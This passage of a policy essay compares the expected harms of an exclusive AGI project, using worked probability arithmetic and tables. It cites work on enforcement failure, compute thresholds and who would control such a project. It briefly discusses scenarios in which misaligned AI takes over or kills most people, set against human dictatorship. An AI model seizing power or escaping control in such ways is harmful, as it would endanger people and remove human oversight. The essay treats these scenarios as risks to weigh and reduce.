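Suppose that without an exclusive project there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills almost everyone and a 3 per cent chance of a lasting world dictatorship. An exclusive project lowers the first chance to 6 per cent but raises the second to 8 per cent. Count the catastrophe as a loss of 1 and the dictatorship as a loss of *b*. The expected losses are:

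- without exclusivity: 0.10 + 0.03*b*
- with exclusivity: 0.06 + 0.08*b*

Exclusivity is worthwhile only if 0.05*b* is less than 0.04, which means dictatorship must be less than 0.8 times as bad as the catastrophe. More generally, *b* must be less than the fall in the chance of catastrophe divided by the rise in the chance of dictatorship.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of dictatorship | Exclusivity pays if *b* is below |
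|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% → 6% | 3% → 8% | 0.8 |
| AI is less dangerous | 2% → 1.2% | 3% → 8% | 0.16 |
| AI is more dangerous, but extra time helps | 40% → 24% | 3% → 8% | 3.2 |
| AI is so dangerous that extra time hardly helps | 90% → 88% | 3% → 8% | 0.4 |
| Several countries share control | 10% → 6% | 3% → 5% | 2 |
| China races harder in response | 10% → 9% | 3% → 8% | 0.2 |

A greater danger from AI doesn't always strengthen the case for a monopoly. The case is strongest for people who think the danger is large but that a careful developer with no competitors could solve the problem in time. People who think nobody can safely build superintelligence soon, as MIRI does, have little reason to let one project try.

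The answer also depends on the alternative. Suppose that a common limit on every developer would leave a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 4 per cent chance of dictatorship. Compared with that limit, an exclusive project would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and raise the chance of dictatorship by four. It would be the better choice only if *b* were below 0.25.

Enforcement may also fail. Suppose that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent, higher than without a ban, because rivals have been working in secret and neglecting safety. The chance of dictatorship stays at 8 per cent because the project and its enforcers still exist. If *f* is the chance that enforcement fails, the overall chance of catastrophe with an exclusive project is

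0.06(1 − *f*) + 0.12*f*

When *f* is 25 per cent, this comes to 7.5 per cent, and exclusivity is worthwhile only if *b* is below 0.5. When *f* is 50 per cent, *b* must be below 0.2. Once *f* reaches two thirds, exclusivity isn't worthwhile however mild the dictatorship, because the chance of catastrophe is at least as high as without a ban.

A failed ban could well be worse than none, as Forethought fears in the case of Plan A.

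Many people would put *b* well below 1, since people might one day escape a dictatorship. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) tentatively leans the other way. It argues that a person willing to seize the world would probably be less moral than average, and could be sadistic or vengeful. Developers at least try to train AI to be kind and honest, and an AI able to take over would probably make fewer disastrous mistakes.

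The paper also gives reasons for doubt. If an AI has taken over, its training has already gone badly wrong, so today's polite models may be a poor guide to its values. Future models will be trained more on completing tasks and less on being good to people. The paper also mostly compares outcomes by how good the long-term future would be, which matters less to someone mainly concerned with whether people alive today survive.

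### What the disagreement depends on

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and say they haven't modelled how it trades off against concentrated power. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. These figures are opinions, many from 2023, about the total risk. The calculation depends on how much a monopoly would reduce that risk, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

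Estimates of how long exclusivity has to last range from a few months, for MacAskill's pauses, to the decades that Scher and colleagues would prepare for because they warn that even five years might not be enough. The longer an enforcement apparatus exists, the more chances someone has to abuse it. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a ruler turned it against the public, the chance of that happening would be about 5 per cent over five years and 26 per cent over thirty. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since no comparable system has existed long enough to measure the risk.

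The evidence is better on how long a lead lasts. The American lead on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and American AI companies today have a lead of perhaps six months. A monopoly that has to last much longer than these leads will depend heavily on coercion.

Frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips, but Scher and colleagues warn that training efficiency can improve in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could, with little warning, make training runs below a previously safe threshold dangerous.

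Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on their website that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if research continues. This roughly matches the usual estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for training by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^19 in ten years. A laptop doing ten trillion useful operations a second could finish that in about three weeks, if it had enough memory. But nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

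**Who controls the apparatus.** Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that an American national project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people, even if every American had an equal say. Americans probably wouldn't have an equal say. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

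Bostrom suggests letting people and governments around the world buy shares in AGI companies. On a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he gives an American national project 0.96 and world share ownership about 0.90 to 0.92. Share ownership is therefore fairer, but still extremely unequal. One version of the plan would also have a single company and restrict its competitors' access to chips, so it would still need enforcers.

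*AGI and World Government* prefers a coalition of democracies because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI coalition. This difference is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to a global vote, but 31 per cent is high enough that the coalition would need strong safeguards. The survey measures general approval of these forms of government and does not show how governments would behave if they controlled AGI.

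The answer depends partly on whether anyone can dismantle the enforcement apparatus. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient, and that those who gain power through AI would probably use it to entrench themselves. The historical evidence is more encouraging for ordinary agencies. Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear reactors in 1954 and its bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, and neither agency involved had any way to defy the law.

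A government could probably close a chip inspectorate, because the inspectorate would depend on soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Some rulers who depended on such people have given up much greater power, as Brazil's generals did in 1985. The leaders of a project with superintelligence might not need anyone else's cooperation, and there is no precedent for making people in that position give up power.
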